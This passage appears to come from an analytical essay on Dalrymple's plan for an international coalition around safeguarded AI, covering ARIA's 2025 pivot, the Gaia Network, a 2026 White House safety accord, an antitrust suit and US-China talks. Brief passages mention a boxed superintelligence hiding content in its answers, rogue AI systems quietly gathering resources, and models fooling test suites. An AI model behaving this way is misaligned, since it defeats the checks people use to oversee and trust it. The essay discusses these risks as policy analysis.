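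The draft also suggests a position between member and outsider. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes signing a treaty alongside China difficult. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government willing to limit its AI companies but not to endorse the deployed system could have a similar arrangement with Dalrymple's coalition. In return for accepting inspections, it could get access to chips, a guaranteed share of the benefits and a right to be consulted.

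## How far the coalition got between 2023 and 2026

Nobody has yet founded Dalrymple's coalition, so no government has had to decide whether to join it. In 2023 he hoped that AI companies would have made their first joint commitments by now. His roadmap, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, gives dates that assume everything goes as fast as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | State in December 2026 |
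|---|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Theory under way, few prototypes |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Skipped |
| Joint commitments by laboratories | Late 2024 or 2025, at the latest 2028 | None |
| International consortium | 2029 | None |

Dalrymple thought the critical stage would be getting the laboratories to agree formally to invest more in the architecture together. Before asking them, he wanted introductions to their chief executives, a precise request and a public statement backed by famous researchers. He also wanted respected people inside the companies to be already working on the plan, which he expected to be the hard part. He hoped to start discussing the consortium in 2024 and to have it in place by 2029, because a later date would feel like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly.

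None of the stages includes a promise to hold back AI development, although Kolly and Segerie thought the plan needed a pause of at least a year. Presumably the consortium would have negotiated one. Leaving the most demanding request until last may help persuade companies to join, but a company could then make all the earlier commitments without revealing whether it would ever stop racing its competitors.

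### Research without the laboratories

The early research projects were small. In one, researchers would build a toy version of Super Mario to try out infra-Bayesian methods, then apply the same methods to power grids. In others, they would train language models to write formal models and guide the search for proofs.

Segerie reviewed the results about two years later, before ARIA changed course. A large team of mathematicians was working on the theory, and general progress in language models had nearly solved the problem of writing formal models. But nobody had built the Super Mario demonstration or the proof-search tools. This lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, couldn't work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.

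A working prototype would help recruit coalition members as well as test the mathematics. Few ministers could judge a treatise on category theory, but many could understand a demonstration in which a proof guarantees that a game character avoids every pit. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said there was still no world-modelling tool that people could try and that he expected useful ones at the end of 2027. Some applied work had already started. ARIA says a team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work.

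Segerie thought that ARIA's money had made the projects inside AI companies unnecessary and that the laboratories' commitments were "almost here". He pointed to the programme's funding and to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a public statement that Dalrymple published in 2024 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, also became the programme's scientific director.

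That judgement was generous. Dalrymple wanted the statement before he approached the laboratories, and it describes a family of technical approaches without committing any company to fund one. The £59 million came from the British government, so Dalrymple could hire mathematicians without first persuading a chief executive. But the projects he skipped were his best chance of winning allies inside the companies.

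Segerie was more pessimistic about the politics. He called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought" and said politicians would not seriously consider a "CERN for AI". He thought this was a problem for every plan of this kind, including Dalrymple's. He praised Dalrymple for building coalitions, evidently meaning the researchers and funders Dalrymple had brought together, but thought the system would probably not be ready in time.

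### The countries ARIA had in mind

In the revised 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped the programme would start international collaborations "pioneered by the UK". He was exploring joint workshops, extended research visits and online working groups. He also wanted the organisation that did the programme's machine-learning work to exchange information with similar organisations abroad, so that their systems would be compatible and jointly safe.

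Workshops and visits are ordinary scientific cooperation, and most would have happened between friendly countries anyway. The exchanges between machine-learning organisations could have become the start of a coalition. Several countries would each have had a secure laboratory building safeguarded systems, with an established way to share what the others needed to know.

Dalrymple didn't name his preferred partners, but the countries exempt from Britain's vetting scheme include the United States, Japan, the EU members, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Norway and Switzerland. Including the United States, they could have formed a majority by computing power. A British research agency could hardly have started with China, but a coalition that grew out of these contacts would have had to bring China in later, after its founders had chosen the tools and written many of the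 rules.

### Two reasons for changing course

ARIA abandoned the search for a machine-learning organisation in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling Ammann and the agency's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any of the applicants. The technology officer asked whether they should stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

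He said the reason was that AI had advanced faster than he expected. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his forecasts, so he thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon exist anyway. He did not cite international agreement as a reason.

Ammann added a second reason in the May 2026 thesis. She wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. She didn't explain why consensus had become less likely.

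ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning, about 30% of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools because AI was advancing quickly. It also gave up on getting everyone to use AI through the same safeguards, since consensus looked unlikely, and turned to protecting people from AI that others might misuse. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

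Fast progress would save the coalition's members money if ordinary models could draft the world model and search for proofs, but it would also leave them less time to reach an agreement. The loss of consensus is far more damaging, because the coalition was supposed to provide it. Resilience was already part of Dalrymple's 2024 plan, and a country can start on it alone; for example, a verified firewall protects a British water company even if no other country installs one.

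ARIA also said it had moved its applied work to cybersecurity because rapid AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI has both useful and harmful uses. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service.

The coalition's second job, refraining from racing, is harder than it looked in 2022. If companies are already selling very capable models to the public, accepting the coalition's limits could mean withdrawing products that people have paid for and built businesses on, and customers tend to object more to losing a product than to never having had it.

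Ammann still sees some role for persuasion. She hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what engineers, standards bodies and governance experts believe is possible, but she expects this to happen slowly. The programme ends in 2027, two years before Dalrymple's target date for the consortium.

### What Dalrymple thinks now

Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, no longer believes in its original premise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that once a safe method existed, international coordination would follow, and every party with enough computing power to be dangerous would use that method or an equivalent one. He still thinks the method is technically possible, but that the coordination is no longer politically feasible.

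One of his reasons is China's attempt to make its own version of the chip-printing machines that only ASML can supply. He thinks the project "completely ruins game theory" whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have good enough reason to believe it will. He didn't spell out the argument, but presumably, if both countries expect China to catch up in chips, China has less reason to accept limits now and the US will see any pause as helping China. If the project succeeded, the coalition would also lose its main way of restraining outsiders without force.

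His other reason is that he now fears AI less. He puts the chance of doom below 5%, spread across several dangers, such as engineered pandemics and a military first strike. Only about one percentage point covers the possibility that he is wrong to expect AI systems to tend towards wisdom. He thinks governments and companies have also become less worried, so each now fears a cheating rival more than its own AI. He said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more, which was the accident risk he had assumed in his 2024 game.

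Dalrymple's optimism comes largely from long conversations with the models, and he admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. But a coalition depends on what its members believe, and the evidence on that is mixed. The company heads who publicly supported slowing down in September 2026, after the interview, may be more worried than he thought. He accepted that a big enough warning shot could revive the idea of a shutdown, but thought this unlikely.

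His original schedule now also looks too slow. In 2022 he expected the work to take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032, which he now thinks would be too late to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. The economics look closer to what he hoped. He estimates that between 5% and 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer is best, so a boxed superintelligence could not hide anything in its answer. The target in his 2024 thesis was more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that he changed his mind far more about the politics than about what safeguarded AI could earn.

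He still wants a coalition, but one made up of AI systems. He expects many well-aligned AIs and some rogue ones, and hopes the well-aligned ones will use formal proofs to establish trust and defend people together. This would not require every dangerous government to agree in advance, but it would leave open whose interests the AIs defend when their owners disagree, which the bargaining solver was meant to settle.

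Dalrymple thinks a narrower agreement between governments is feasible. The United States and China could stop companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models and require them to offer those models only through services that block dangerous requests. Both countries could continue to race economically and militarily, so neither would have to trust the other very much. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check because, unlike a training run, the release of a model for anyone to download can't be hidden.

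### The Gaia Network, a route without founders

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, is meant to achieve something like the Open Agency Architecture without a founding coalition. Its designers compare it to the World Wide Web. Each participant publishes a model of something it knows well, such as a farm, and connects it to other people's models. Rival models of the same thing can coexist, and users choose the ones that predict best.

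Participants would join because the network was useful to them. It might give a farmer better planting advice, or an investor a more reliable estimate of a conservation project's results. The designers built a prototype for land use and worked with a conservation organisation in Colombia, but lacked the funding to turn the prototype into a product. They expected networks in different industries to connect once sharing information became profitable. Regulators could eventually use the combined network to guide decisions across the economy.

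This solves the problem of who goes first, since a farmer gains from a good model even if no government joins. It also doesn't have to meet Dalrymple's demanding formal standards at first. The designers argue that bad models will lose influence as their predictions fail, and that the network will get better at filtering them out as it grows.

The argument works best when mistakes show up quickly. A model that gets rainfall wrong will lose users within a season, but one that underestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe could look accurate until the catastrophe happens. The network also gives an AI company no reason to stop racing. Its designers hope that if much of the economy used it, rogue AI systems would find it harder to gather resources unnoticed. This could be a useful defence, but it would come too late if a company built a dangerous system before the network had spread beyond farming.

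ARIA's present strategy partly resembles this approach, in that ARIA will release its tools openly and hope that companies adopt them because they are useful. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested that AI companies could use the tools to train better models, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. This would give the companies a commercial reason to use his methods, but it would also help them build more capable AI.

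### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed that each would form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

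The accord shows that fierce rivals will accept the same obligations on the same day if the government brings them together, which is encouraging for Dalrymple's plan. Nvidia, a major chip supplier, also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon, which own enormous amounts of computing power, did not.

The accord's obligations also carry little competitive risk. Five companies that hired auditors would lose very little if the sixth didn't, whereas five that paused development might lose the race if the sixth continued. The accord is therefore poor evidence that the same companies would keep a promise to hold back development.

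Auditors could eventually supply some of the evidence that a stricter agreement would need. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who can check this might also be able to tell whether a company had stopped a training run. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the December commitments requires a company to show its rivals the results.

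### The antitrust suit

Companies that go further may face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the same day.

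The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is evidence that people inside the companies see the problem much as Dalrymple did, since they want restraint but won't go first. The plaintiffs cite it to show that the companies had begun to coordinate months before the essay.

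The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object only to an agreement, which would make restraint worthwhile for a company that fears losing the race.

The claim may well fail, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals does not by itself show an illegal agreement, and a few friendly public replies fall far short of a contract. The companies would still be safest making vague statements and never making one company's promise conditional on another's, but such statements are also the least useful for building trust.

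Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, though he signed the accord on audits and controls about two weeks later. For now, the companies can get official support for checking their models but not for slowing their development.

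The law is more favourable to the rest of Dalrymple's plan. American courts generally treat joint research more leniently than agreements to limit output, and a 1984 statute reduces the damages that registered research ventures can face. Laboratories would probably face much less legal risk in building a shared world model or proof checker than in agreeing to pause. They could also ask Congress to impose a pause on all of them, which the plaintiffs say they don't oppose.

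### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the coalition, have started talking about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

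Xi's offer is close to the agreement that Dalrymple still considers feasible, but neither side has promised to restrict any model. An incident channel would help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's hospitals and each government needed to know whether the attack was deliberate, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Such channels can still lead to agreements that do set limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. If an AI treaty also took nine years, it would be signed in 2035, six years after Dalrymple wanted his consortium.

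The dispute over distillation shows how hard it would be to write one. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. When the American and Chinese governments discussed the matter in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common elsewhere and not illegal in itself, although leading American companies restrict it in their terms of use.

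An agreement to hold back would need a shared definition of cheating. If American officials regard distillation as theft and Chinese officials regard it as ordinary engineering, they could disagree about whether a training run broke the agreement even after inspectors established what had happened. The coalition would face similar disputes over nearly every limit, and its members would have to resolve them before any proof or inspection could reassure anyone.

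Distillation also weakens American control over chips, because a developer that learns from a rival's model needs less computing power to reach the same level. A majority of compute would therefore give the coalition less control over China than the earlier figures suggest. Companies could make distillation harder by limiting access to their best models, which would also reduce misuse, but Beijing might see this as another export control.

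The same dependence could make an American pause less risky. If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, they will have less to copy once those models stop improving, and overtaking them will be harder than catching up. How much this would help depends on how important distillation is. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States has more room to slow down than its government tends to assume.
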